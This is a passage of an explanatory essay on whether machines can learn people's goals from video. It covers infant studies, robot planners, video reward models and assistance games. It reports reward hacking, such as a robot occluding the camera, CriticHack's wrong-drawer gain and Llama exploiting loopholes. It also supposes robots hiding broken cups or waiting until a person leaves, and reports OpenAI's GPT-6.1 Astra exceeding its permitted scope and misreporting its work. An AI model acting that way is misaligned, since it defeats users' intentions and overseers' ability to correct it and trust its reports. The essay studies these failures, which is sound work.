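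That comparison favors the label, because the label determines which rule applies in this dataset. In a fairer later experiment, both networks saw extra frames that showed whether the actor could move by itself, a cue that five-month-olds use. One network learned to sort actors by this cue before it learned the prediction task, and it scored nearly 100%. The other had to learn everything at once, and it scored about 60% with 640 examples and 85% with the largest dataset. Someone still had to choose animacy as the first thing to learn and label the actors for that stage.

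They also made 200 short videos of this kind, showed each to one adult, and gave them all to eight vision-language models. The table shows how often people and the newer model from each of four companies chose the expected continuation. Newer models have since appeared.

| | Animate actor | Inanimate actor |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 81% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 58% |
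| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 94% |

Only Qwen 3.5 Plus clearly did well on both. Claude Opus 4.6 usually predicted that the actor, whether a girl or a ball, would return to the same place. The adults' 75% is not a firm ceiling either, because each video showed only one approach, which is weak evidence of a preference. With the same starting point, the Bayesian model above would assign a probability of only 2/3 to the same object. All eight models had learned from text, so even the best score is little evidence of what can be learned from video alone.

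### What language adds

Language seems to matter more for understanding other people's beliefs than their goals. Children are usually around four, and already talk fluently, when they begin to pass tests that require them to say where a mistaken person will look. But other abilities also develop with age, so people whose language is unusually advanced or delayed for their age provide better evidence of language's role.

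Deaf people in Nicaragua created a new sign language after schools first brought them together in the late 1970s. Pyers and Senghas (2009) compared the first signers, by then adults, with younger people who had learned a richer version of the language. The older group used fewer signs for thinking and knowing, and did worse on a false-belief test that relied on pictures. About two years later, many of them had learned such signs, and their scores had improved. The groups were small, but even with normal human minds and more than twenty years of watching people, the first signers did not initially find the test easy.

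Varley and Siegal (2000) studied a man with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. He could no longer understand or produce sentences, yet he passed tests of reasoning about other people's false beliefs. An adult can evidently reason about beliefs without grammar. But he had used language for most of his life, so his case doesn't show that someone could learn to reason this way without language.

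Apes are a purer case because they never had language. Krupenye and colleagues (2016) showed apes films in which a person looks for something that was moved without his knowledge. The apes tended to look first where he would wrongly expect to find it. If they did so because they understood his false belief, then even that understanding doesn't require language. However, the experiment measured anticipatory looking, which has proved unreliable with toddlers, and the apes might also have learned a rule that people search where they last saw a thing. A machine could learn that rule from video too, and the rule would be enough for the case of a cup in the wrong cupboard.

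### From a crib to a camera

Infants can infer simple goals without understanding sentences. This doesn't mean a network could do the same from video alone, because infants use more than what they see.

One difference between infants and video models is what they start with. A nine-month-old has been awake for roughly 3,000 hours, less than 1% of the length of V-JEPA 2's training video, so the amount of footage probably doesn't explain why they differ. Csibra argues that infants don't need much experience of people to attribute goals, because they attribute them even to animated balls. An inborn expectation that agents pursue goals efficiently would explain this and supply part of what observation alone can't. The evidence that this expectation is inborn is suggestive at best, because even a three-month-old has had hundreds of hours of experience to learn from. If it is inborn, a machine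 would have to get it from engineers or from some other feature of its training.

Infants also learn by acting. In 2005, Sommerville, Woodward and Needham gave three-month-olds Velcro mittens that let them pick up toys. After a few minutes of this, the infants passed Woodward's test, which others their age fail. The infants in Woo and colleagues' study managed without such practice, so it isn't essential, but it clearly helps. It is also only a small part of what infants do. A baby who pushes a cup off a high chair sees it fall, hears it break and watches a parent's face change. In effect, she has tested an unstated constraint that the parent might never have revealed by carrying cups. A system that only watches recordings can observe this only if someone else pushes a cup in one of them.

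Infants also share needs with the people they watch, so an infant who gets thirsty has a good first guess about why someone reaches for a cup. Such guesses can be wrong. In a 1997 study by Repacholi and Gopnik, an adult acted delighted by raw broccoli and disgusted by crackers, then held out her hand. The 14-month-olds mostly gave her the crackers, which they liked themselves, while the 18-month-olds gave her the broccoli. A machine wouldn't have this bias, but it would also lack the first guess, which is usually right.

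The infant experiments also provide little evidence about whether infants understand what people want to avoid. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out that research on early goal understanding had looked only at goals that people approach. When a hand takes the bear and leaves the ball, researchers usually assume that infants see someone who wants the bear, though the same movement would fit someone who dislikes the ball. Unstated constraints are mostly about things to avoid, so even complete success on Woodward's test would not show that an infant could learn from the woman's four trips that she wants to avoid breaking the cups.

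Infants cannot understand some purposes. An infant may notice that a toy goes with a certain person, but not that the person has lent it and expects it back. No infant understands a promise, or why moving someone's things is an intrusion unless that person has given permission. Understanding actions may not be enough to learn these things. Tomasello and colleagues (2005), in *Understanding and sharing intentions*, note that some other primates understand more about intentional action than scientists once believed, but don't take part in social and cultural life as children do. If one of the four cups belongs to a neighbor and the woman has promised to return it tonight, she may still carry it to the sink exactly as she carries the other three.

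## Acting on an inferred goal

An 18-month-old who works out that an adult wants a dropped marker usually hands it over. A machine needs the inferred goal in a form it can act on. Engineers can represent the goal as a picture of the desired result or a score to maximize, or they can have the machine act while the person's goal is still uncertain.

### A picture of the result

Assran and colleagues adapted V-JEPA 2 to control a robot arm and gave it goals as images. They kept the video encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm remotely operated by people. The recordings included failed attempts and had no labels for task or success. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the representation of the next frame from the current frame and an action, which is a small change in the gripper's position, angle and opening.

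To act, the system searches for the action that minimizes this distance:

‖ predicted representation after the action − encoder(goal image) ‖₁

The planner samples 800 possible actions, keeps the best ones, samples more like them, and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot carries out the resulting action, takes a new picture and plans again. Planning takes 16 seconds per action, and each action moves the gripper at most about 13 centimeters.

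The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training video, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a robot model they trained by behavioral cloning to reach image goals.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
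| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

The robot had more help with picking up and placing an object than with grasping one, which may be why picking and placing looks easier. For picking and placing, it received three images in turn, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The researchers also decided how many steps the robot spent on each image and tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

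### What a picture includes and omits

A photograph of four whole cups in the sink specifies the goal much better than "table empty", because neither broken cups nor a stack on the floor would match it. A photograph can also include things nobody thought to mention, such as an unbroken vase on the windowsill. If the user of the Outcome Pump could have set the goal with a picture of the mother standing on the lawn, the explosion would not have matched it, though she might still have inhaled enough smoke to die that night.

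The picture also specifies details that don't matter. Suppose the photograph shows a newspaper on the counter, and the woman has since picked it up to read. The robot could get closer to the goal image by taking the newspaper from her and putting it back. Nothing in the image distinguishes the cups, which she cares about, from the newspaper. The distance measure weights each difference by its effect on the encoder's output, and a missing newspaper may have a larger effect than a cracked cup. V-JEPA 2's training encourages it to ignore unpredictable details, but this may not exclude the newspaper, since an object lying on a counter is easy to predict.

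Anything the camera can't see has no effect on the distance. The robot could spill tea on a rug outside the picture, wake the baby, or put away a cup that the neighbor is expecting back tonight, all without increasing the distance. The robot's method also matters only if it changes the predicted picture. If the robot pushed a toddler out of the frame on its way to the sink, the final image could still match the goal image perfectly.

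V-JEPA 2-AC has little opportunity to find such shortcuts because it plans one short movement at a time and people choose the intermediate images. Assran and colleagues want to extend it to longer plans without those images, which would make it more useful but let the machine determine more of the method. They also suggest stating goals in language. People could then tell the robot to ignore the newspaper, but it would no longer be learning without language.

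### Rewarding what an expert would probably do

A reward function can score what happens along the way as well as the result. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a way to get one from video without text. Their method, VIPER, trains a model to predict the next frame in videos of experts. It then rewards an agent at each step:

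reward = ln P(next frame | recent frames) + β × exploration bonus

The first term is high when the agent's behavior looks like what an expert would do next. The bonus is there because the most probable behavior may be unlike anything an expert does. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but even that sequence is extremely unlikely to occur.

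The 28 simulated tasks used to test VIPER involved moving bodies, Atari games and robot arms. VIPER did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward in the first two groups. It outperformed them on the robot tasks, because the true reward there came only after a long sequence of correct actions. VIPER also trained one robot arm to do a task that the videos never showed that arm doing.

However, the expert videos came from agents trained on the true rewards and from planning programs with full information about the scene. In most tests, the video model also received a number identifying the task. The experiments therefore don't show that the method would work with ordinary recordings of people.

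They do show how errors in the score affect behavior. In the robot videos, the arm moved so little between frames that the model assigned a high probability to standing still, and agents learned to hardly move. Using only every fourth frame helped. In the Pong videos, the expert's opponent never scored. Once an agent lost a point, the scoreboard showed a score that was absent from the training videos. The reward then became unreliable and the agent played erratically. Hiding the scoreboard made its play more stable. Escontrela and colleagues also warn that agents may prefer situations in which the next frame is easy to predict.

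An example with invented numbers shows how this could lead to broken cups. Suppose there is no exploration bonus, and each frame scores −3 while the machine carries cups and −1 while it stands still, because movement is harder to predict. Over 600 frames, carrying scores −1,800 and standing still scores −600. Sweeping the cups off the table is very unlike what an expert would do, so it scores −50 per frame, but it takes only 20 frames. If the machine then stands still for the other 580, its total is −1,580, which is better than carrying. Once the broken cups have been on the floor for longer than the model's window of recent frames (16 frames in most of VIPER's tests), the model predicts that they will stay there.

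### The wrong drawer

Machines have earned high visual scores without doing the task since at least 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to grasp an object. People repeatedly chose the better of two short clips, and the researchers trained a reward model on their choices. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

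Many newer reward models estimate how much of a task a robot has completed. *Event2Reward* (2026) describes several, including one that learns from the order of frames in expert videos, since later frames are usually closer to the goal. Others use general vision-language models. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that when models such as GPT-5 scored the robots, the robots mainly failed by raising their estimated progress without completing the task. A robot could get a moderate score just by bringing objects close together or lining them up. The paper's own specialized reward model more often failed by giving scores too flat or noisy to learn from.

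Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a case that is harder to notice because the robot also gets better at its task. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using Robometer, a reward model that scores eight camera frames against a written instruction. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%. The share of attempts in which the robot failed but opened the upper drawer further also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of success, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

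The researchers then ran the trained policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials per row of this table. The last row is for a corrected version of Robometer.

| Reward used in training | Middle drawer opened | Failed, upper drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True success | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Corrected Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |

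The formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original policy explains this result. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(score / λ). Before training, the average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and about 0.18 for the remaining attempts, most of which made little progress. If every attempt had its group's average score and λ were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. Wrong-drawer failures can therefore become more common even if Robometer scores them below successes, as long as they score higher than the attempts they replace.

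Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the rate fell to 54%, little better than chance, but such failures were a small share of the total. A developer who checked only the overall accuracy and the rising success rate would have missed the problem and concluded that training was going well.

Opening the wrong drawer was an ordinary mistake under the instruction, but it earned the robot the high score it was trained to get, in a way its users would reject. Luo and colleagues also tested a more extreme case, in which a robot had to stack a red cube that sat beside a similar decoy. Before training the robot, they predicted that training would favor the decoy in one of three arrangements. In that arrangement, the share of attempts that stacked the decoy rose from 20% to 69%. In the other two,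 training eliminated the error.

In the correction, the simulator returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its original place, then the images are scored again. The robot therefore gets no credit for opening the wrong drawer. A simpler rule, which gave zero reward whenever another object moved, failed because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. The correction doesn't work on recorded video of a real kitchen, and someone still has to identify which objects are part of the task.

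Robometer uses language, so this does not test learning from video alone. But a score learned from silent video could go wrong in the same way if an unwanted result looked like progress.

### Letting the person keep the goal

An assistance game represents a goal without treating any picture or score as a complete statement of what the person wants. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game between a person and an assistant who share one reward function. The reward depends on parameters θ, which describe the goal. The person knows θ from the start, but the assistant has only a probability distribution over its possible values. Both try to maximize the same expected total:

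E[∑ γᵗ⁻¹ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)]

Here a_H is the person's action, a_R is the assistant's, and γ is the discount factor. The person's actions change the world and also give the assistant evidence about θ.

Suppose the woman leaves a half-full cup of tea on the table, and the assistant estimates a 0.7 probability that she has finished with it. Emptying the cup earns 10 points if she has finished and loses 30 if she hasn't, an average of −2. If waiting a minute loses 1 point but shows whether she comes back for the tea, the assistant can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1, or 6 points, by waiting. A machine that acted only on its best guess would pour the tea away at once.

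Uncertainty can also give the assistant a reason to accept correction. If the probability that she has finished is 0.9, emptying the cup at once earns 6 points on average. If the assistant instead reaches slowly enough for her to stop it, and she stops it only when she still wants the tea, the average rises to 9. This reason depends on what the assistant believes about her. If it were certain that she had finished, letting her stop it would gain nothing. If it thought she would stop it at random half the time, it would expect only 3 points from letting her do so, and would do better to empty the cup at once.

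The Outcome Pump favored any future in which nobody pressed the Regret Button. In an assistance game, pressing the button would be evidence that the outcome was bad, and preventing the press would not make the outcome better. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive people into giving good feedback. They also warn that this depends on the assistant and the person sharing the whole reward. An assistant rewarded only for its own actions might try to keep the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

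### Planning for more than one goal

Simulated driving provides evidence that a machine should plan for several possible goals at once. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot car that meets another car at an intersection and must infer whether that car will go straight or turn left. The inference problem is similar to the one in an assistance game, though this isn't one, because each driver has their own goals. A network trained on 560 simulated encounters, without labels for the drivers' goals, learned to compute a posterior over the other car's destination from its recent movements.

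The table shows the collision rates in trials where the other car turned left. The researchers counted a collision whenever the cars came closer together than they ever did when the robot knew the other car's goal.

| What the robot planned for | Other car arrived first | Robot arrived first |
|---|---|---|
| The whole posterior | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| The most probable goal in the posterior | 0.78% | 2.24% |
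| The goal that best fit the movements, ignoring the prior | 17.05% | 7.59% |

The percentages in the middle column fit a total of 129 trials, so 0.78% was probably a single collision. Most of the improvement came from using the posterior at all, since it accounts for how often cars turn left. Before the other car reaches the intersection, its movements fit both goals equally well, so a method that ignores the prior may settle on either. Planning for the whole posterior reduced collisions a little further, but it also made the robot slightly more cautious than necessary in a few trials where the other car went straight.

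A separate experiment compared the robot with and without camera images. Both versions planned for the whole posterior. In trials where the other car turned left and went first, the collision rate was 0.0% with images and 1.57% without. Blue cars turned left and red cars went straight, so the color indicated which way a car would go. Useful visual evidence in a kitchen, such as the woman glancing back at her tea, would be less clear. The simulated drivers also chose their movements with the same kind of planner that Jain and colleagues built into the robot's model, and real drivers may not fit any such model.

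### Building houses together

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in simple worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues used a version of Minecraft in which a player builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The building area measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten block types including air, which allows over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 point, and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

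A standard reinforcement learning algorithm barely helped the player, even after careful tuning. It had to learn to predict the house while learning to act on those predictions, and its reward depended partly on what the player did. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. Its neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each location, what the player will do next, and the total future reward. It also suggests actions for the assistant. A tree search uses these outputs to compare possible sequences of actions. At each simulated step, it picks a promising action for the assistant, samples a response from the predicted player actions, and averages the reward over the predicted houses. If a block has a 70% chance of being correct, placing it earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4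 points. If the chance is 40%, placing it loses an average of 0.2 points, so the assistant does better to work elsewhere until the player's actions reveal more.

The network then trains on the search results. Removing the search after training did not affect performance, so its main benefit was teaching the network to act well under uncertainty.

Training also required simulated players. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions by five people, half of them with an experienced player as assistant. Models trained by behavioral cloning on these sessions predicted people's actions well but built too slowly, apparently because their errors compounded. Models that only maximized reward built much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. Assistants trained with these reward-maximizing players performed worst, which is a practical example of a misspecified human model. The best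 simulated players combined a cloned policy with a search for high-reward actions. They matched people's building speed and predicted their actions fairly well.

The researchers used these players to compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained by imitation, first on 10,000 simulated building sessions and then on the recordings of the human assistant. The last column of the table comes from a separate study in which 16 people each built a house under four conditions and rated the assistants from 1 to 5.

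| Assistant | Simulated player's actions | House completed | Built by assistant | People's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 90.0% | | |
| Trained by imitation | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | | | | 4.0 |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. The player didn't have to say anything, and the assistant hadn't learned from text.

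The comparison with imitation is less conclusive, because the recordings included only nine sessions with a human assistant. With much more data, an imitator might have been more helpful. But the result shows that an assistant can act usefully on a partly inferred goal even when there are far too many possibilities to consider one by one.

### Harm that no candidate goal includes

The houses in these tests were new to the assistant, but they came from the same collection as its training examples, and every goal was a layout of blocks. The network also learned to predict goals from examples that included the correct layout, which recordings of real people would lack.

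The reward counted only changes that moved the blocks closer to the blueprint or farther from it. It had no term for harm outside the layout, such as annoying the player or waking someone in the next room. This was reasonable in a game where only the blocks mattered, but it means the results provide little evidence about unstated constraints.

Uncertainty about θ doesn't solve this problem because, as in inverse planning, a goal missing from the assistant's list has zero probability. If none of the kitchen assistant's candidate reward functions includes noise, it has no reason to wait or watch for the woman's reaction to noise, however unsure it is about the tea. If she rushes in with a finger to her lips, it has to explain this another way, perhaps by inferring that she doesn't want the cups moved.

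Even a small probability that waking the baby matters could change what the assistant does. If the assistant gave a 5% chance to a reward function in which waking the baby loses 100 points, a noisy method that was sure to wake the baby would have an expected loss of 5 points. If each second of delay loses 1 point, the assistant would choose a quiet method that took 4 seconds longer. But the assistant can't learn that 5% from the woman's trips to the sink if they never tested whether she avoids waking the baby. The engineers would have to include it, or the assistant would have to learn it from some other behavior.

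## Whether understanding a goal makes a system respect it

Suppose a video model has learned that a woman in a kitchen doesn't want her cups to break. A robot that uses the model could still sweep them onto the floor. Her wish protects the cups only if the model represents it, people can find and use that representation (for example, to check a plan), and the robot's choices depend on that representation. The model might represent the wish because doing so helps predict her actions.

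Sweeping earned 98 points and carrying earned 40 under the reward function that counted only an empty table and the time taken. If the model also predicts that she will cry out when the cups break, both scores stay the same, because neither includes her reaction. The prediction could even make things worse, because if she usually stops the arm when it moves toward the cups, a robot that can predict this will score better by waiting until she leaves the room.

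A system's choices can also depend on a representation that nobody has found. A policy trained to copy the woman may carry cups carefully because it has inferred what she is doing. If no engineer can locate that inference in the network, nobody can check in advance what the policy will do with a tray.

### A usable judge of outcomes

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made it much easier to find and use a machine's knowledge of human values. OpenAI's GPT-4 could tell people which outcomes were good or bad about as well as an average person. A system that understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4 gave its judgments openly. Developers could therefore have such a model score descriptions of outcomes and use those scores as the reward for training another system. Barnett did not claim that this would make the other system care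 about the outcomes.

He did claim that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had expected such a function to be hard to obtain. He cited a 2017 talk in which Soares used the sorcerer's apprentice to show how a goal can omit most of what a person cares about. Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger replied that they had always expected a very intelligent system to understand what people want, and that the hard part was making it act on that understanding. Yudkowsky compared a good model of human judgment to smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would help even though friction in the bearings isn't the main obstacle.

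Bensinger argued that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than wrong preferences. A system that reasons badly about people will probably reason badly about other things too, so its errors will show up. But a system that doesn't care about people can still be excellent at astrophysics. A critic objected that trainers can penalize bad choices just as they penalize bad predictions. Bensinger replied that a system that wants to calculate digits of pi, and believes that pleasing its trainers will help, would earn the same reward in training as a system with the intended goal.

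Barnett seems right that a judge people can consult is a real gain, since developers can use it to train a system and to check its plans. But a good judge doesn't guarantee that the system will act well. In the drawer experiment, the reward model could usually tell success from failure, yet training on its scores made one kind of failure more common.

In the same discussion, David Krueger, another AI researcher, raised the concern that a system whose values differ slightly from people's might be safe as a chatbot but not as a robot. He reasoned that acting in the physical world gives it many more ways to exploit the difference.

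### Judging outcomes without words

Nobody can ask a video model whether a person would find an outcome acceptable. V-JEPA 2, for example, turns a clip into lists of numbers and doesn't accept questions as input.

A probe is probably the closest substitute. People could label clips as acceptable or unacceptable by pressing one of two buttons, and researchers would train the probe on those labels. Someone would still have to make normative assumptions about which results are unacceptable. If the model already represents the difference between whole and broken cups, the probe might need few examples.

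But a probe is trained only on the distinction that its labels define, and it may learn a simpler one. If every unacceptable clip shows something broken, the probe may learn to detect breakage and then classify a clip of a robot pushing a toddler aside as acceptable. A user also can't ask a probe for its reasons or tell it that one of the cups belongs to a neighbor, as they could with a language model. Even a successful probe would show only that the probed model contains the information, and the robot's planner might never use it.

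Engineers could also show people the predicted result of a plan before the robot acts. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts representations, so they would need another network to turn these into pictures. The pictures might lack details the model had learned to ignore, such as a crack in a cup. The planner also considers 8,000 candidates for each movement. A person who spent five seconds on each would need about 11 hours to check them all, so in practice people could check only the plan the robot chose.

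The robot could instead predict the woman's reaction to each result. If the model was trained on video of many people wincing at broken cups, predicting a wince is a little like asking her whether she would mind, which the robot can't do without language. Engineers would still have to decide which reactions count as objections. A robot that minimizes predicted objections might also learn to hide the broken pieces, because she can't object to damage she hasn't noticed.

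*The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) argues that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication. This seems too strong for simple goals, since the Minecraft assistant responded to corrections without any words. The claim is more plausible for promises and permissions, which people mostly give in words.

### Costs and guardrails

LeCun proposes to make a system safe through the way it chooses its actions. In his lecture slides, he calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning" (LeCun, 2024). Fine-tuning here means further training on examples of good answers. In a published conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that such training can cover common questions but always leaves out many rare ones, on which a language model may fail.

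In Yann LeCun's alternative, someone specifies a target state, and the system uses a world model to search for a sequence of actions that reaches it. Brown University's report on a lecture he gave there (2026) calls such models crucial for safe and meaningful action. In June he told a conference that world models could lead to systems that anticipate the results of their own actions, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

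The full design also includes built-in costs and guardrails. In outline, the system looks for the plan with the lowest total:

cost of the predicted outcome = distance from the target + built-in costs

A system with guardrails considers only plans whose predicted outcomes satisfy every guardrail. If a guardrail forbids breaking cups and the system's world model predicts that a sweep of the robot's arm will break them, the system rejects that plan before the arm moves. The check applies to every plan, including ones that nobody thought of during training.

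This is an advantage because the system's choices depend on the costs and guardrails by construction, so developers don't have to hope that training produced the right preferences. But even if the world model contains a great deal about what the woman wants, the planner will use only the part that the costs and guardrails measure. LeCun tells Manyika that people will still be the "boss" of AI systems and tell them what to work on. Someone who chooses the task still relies on the costs and guardrails to determine how the system does it.

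### A cost that has to be learned

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that engineers can write a cost for a low battery in a line of code, but nobody knows how to write one for harming a person. He was objecting to the design LeCun had described in a 2022 paper. The paper only briefly mentions costs that would make the system kind to people, so Byrnes had to guess how they would work. In his version, people score video from the robot's camera for signs that the humans in it are doing well. A network learns to predict these scores, and engineers freeze it and install it as a built-in cost.

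Byrnes gives two examples of how this could fail. The network might give an excellent score to people strapped into beds on a heroin drip who keep thanking the robot. Or the robot might discover that adding strange textures to a film of happy people makes it score even higher, and want to watch that film on a loop. The labelers never saw either situation, and a planner that searches for the best score will tend to find the cases the network gets wrong.

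A network that checks plans for harm becomes less safe as the planner gets better at generating options. Suppose, for illustration, that the network wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans and that its errors are independent. Suppose also that harmful plans are faster, so the planner chooses any that the network approves. If the planner considers ten harmful plans, the chance that the network approves at least one is about 10%. If it considers 100, the chance is about 63%.

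Freezing the cost network can also cause a problem if it takes the world model's representations as input and the world model keeps learning. The numbers in those representations may come to stand for different things, while the frozen network still scores them as if their meanings had not changed.

Byrnes also objects to other built-in costs LeCun's paper suggests, which resemble hunger, pain and curiosity. These would give a system reasons to gain resources and keep people from switching it off, and those reasons could outweigh its concern for people.

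The heroin example assumes a machine far more capable than today's robots. The underlying problem has already appeared on a small scale, for instance when VIPER's agents earned high rewards by hardly moving. But Byrnes's argument doesn't show that a good cost function is impossible. He thinks the part of the human brain that does this job might amount to a few hundred lines of code, though nobody knows what they are.

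Roman Leventov replied that the design might be safe if modified. He suggested a separate module, the Altruism Controller, that records how much of each plan's appeal comes from kindness to people and how much from things like saving power. A robot may reasonably open a cabinet in whatever way uses the least energy, but its plans for the day should mostly depend on the people it serves. If self-interest plays an unusually large part in a plan, the module makes the system reconsider the plan.

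Leventov acknowledged that the module could fail and that the robot might tamper with it. The module would also miss the failures in Byrnes's examples. If the network classifies drugged people as happy, the module will record the plan as exceptionally kind. Leventov also proposed training extra networks to check whether plans meet human standards in ethics, science and other fields. Byrnes answered that he wouldn't know what code to write for this even if only one person's opinions counted.

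### Misunderstanding on purpose

A better understanding of what people mean can also make it easier to follow their words without doing what they want. The cognitive scientists Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers give the example of a child watching a video who is told it is time to put the tablet down. The child puts the tablet on a table and keeps watching. The child understood what the parent meant and used that understanding to find another reading that the words allowed.

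The Outcome Pump threw the mother into the air because it had no understanding of what its user meant, while the child understands the parent but wants something else. According to Ullman and Bridgers, the remedy depends on which of these is the problem. Extra conditions won't stop a determined genie, because each one can contain another loophole. A parent can instead add "you know what I mean", which appeals to an understanding the parent and child share. The phrase would have no effect on a machine that only maximizes a score and doesn't infer why someone chose that score.

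Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, surveyed 260 parents about 425 children and found that exploiting loopholes in requests was common. They propose that children do this when their goals conflict with their parents' and they also feel pressure to cooperate. According to the workshop version of *Loopholes*, the behavior emerges around ages five to six. Children begin to pick up dropped markers for adults years earlier, which suggests that exploiting a request takes more understanding than helping does.

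*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) found similar behavior in language models. The researchers told models to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as possible, but also to comply with a user, who then asked for "some" of them. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, and generally did so even when it had 10,000. When asked separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one, it always answered correctly.

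The researchers had given the models a goal that conflicted with the user's, so the experiment doesn't show that models look for loopholes unprompted. The comparison between models is more informative because a correct answer about the user's intention didn't predict whether a model would respect it. Five models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series understood the request equally well and tended to give more than one object. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the method could work with any system that can answer questions. For a video model, researchers would first need a reliable way to probe it for what the person wanted.

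### An agent that exceeded its limits

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to do complex tasks with little human help. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

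In this case, learning from language and being able to receive limits in words did not make the model reliably stay within those limits. The model may have misjudged what the user had authorized, or it may have known and continued anyway, and the case doesn't show which. Its inaccurate accounts of its work could suggest that it had something to hide, but they could also be mistakes. To find out whether it knew, researchers could ask the model what the user had authorized each time it went too far, much as Choi and colleagues asked about the rings.

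The model had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI finds it difficult to make an agent persist through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. Greater persistence could explain why the model exceeded its limits more often, even if it understood them no less well. OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause.

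LeCun told Fortune that incidents in which AI agents went rogue came instead from leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run agents (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). A better sandbox would limit the damage an agent can do during tests, but it would help less with a household robot, which has to reach the cups to do its job.
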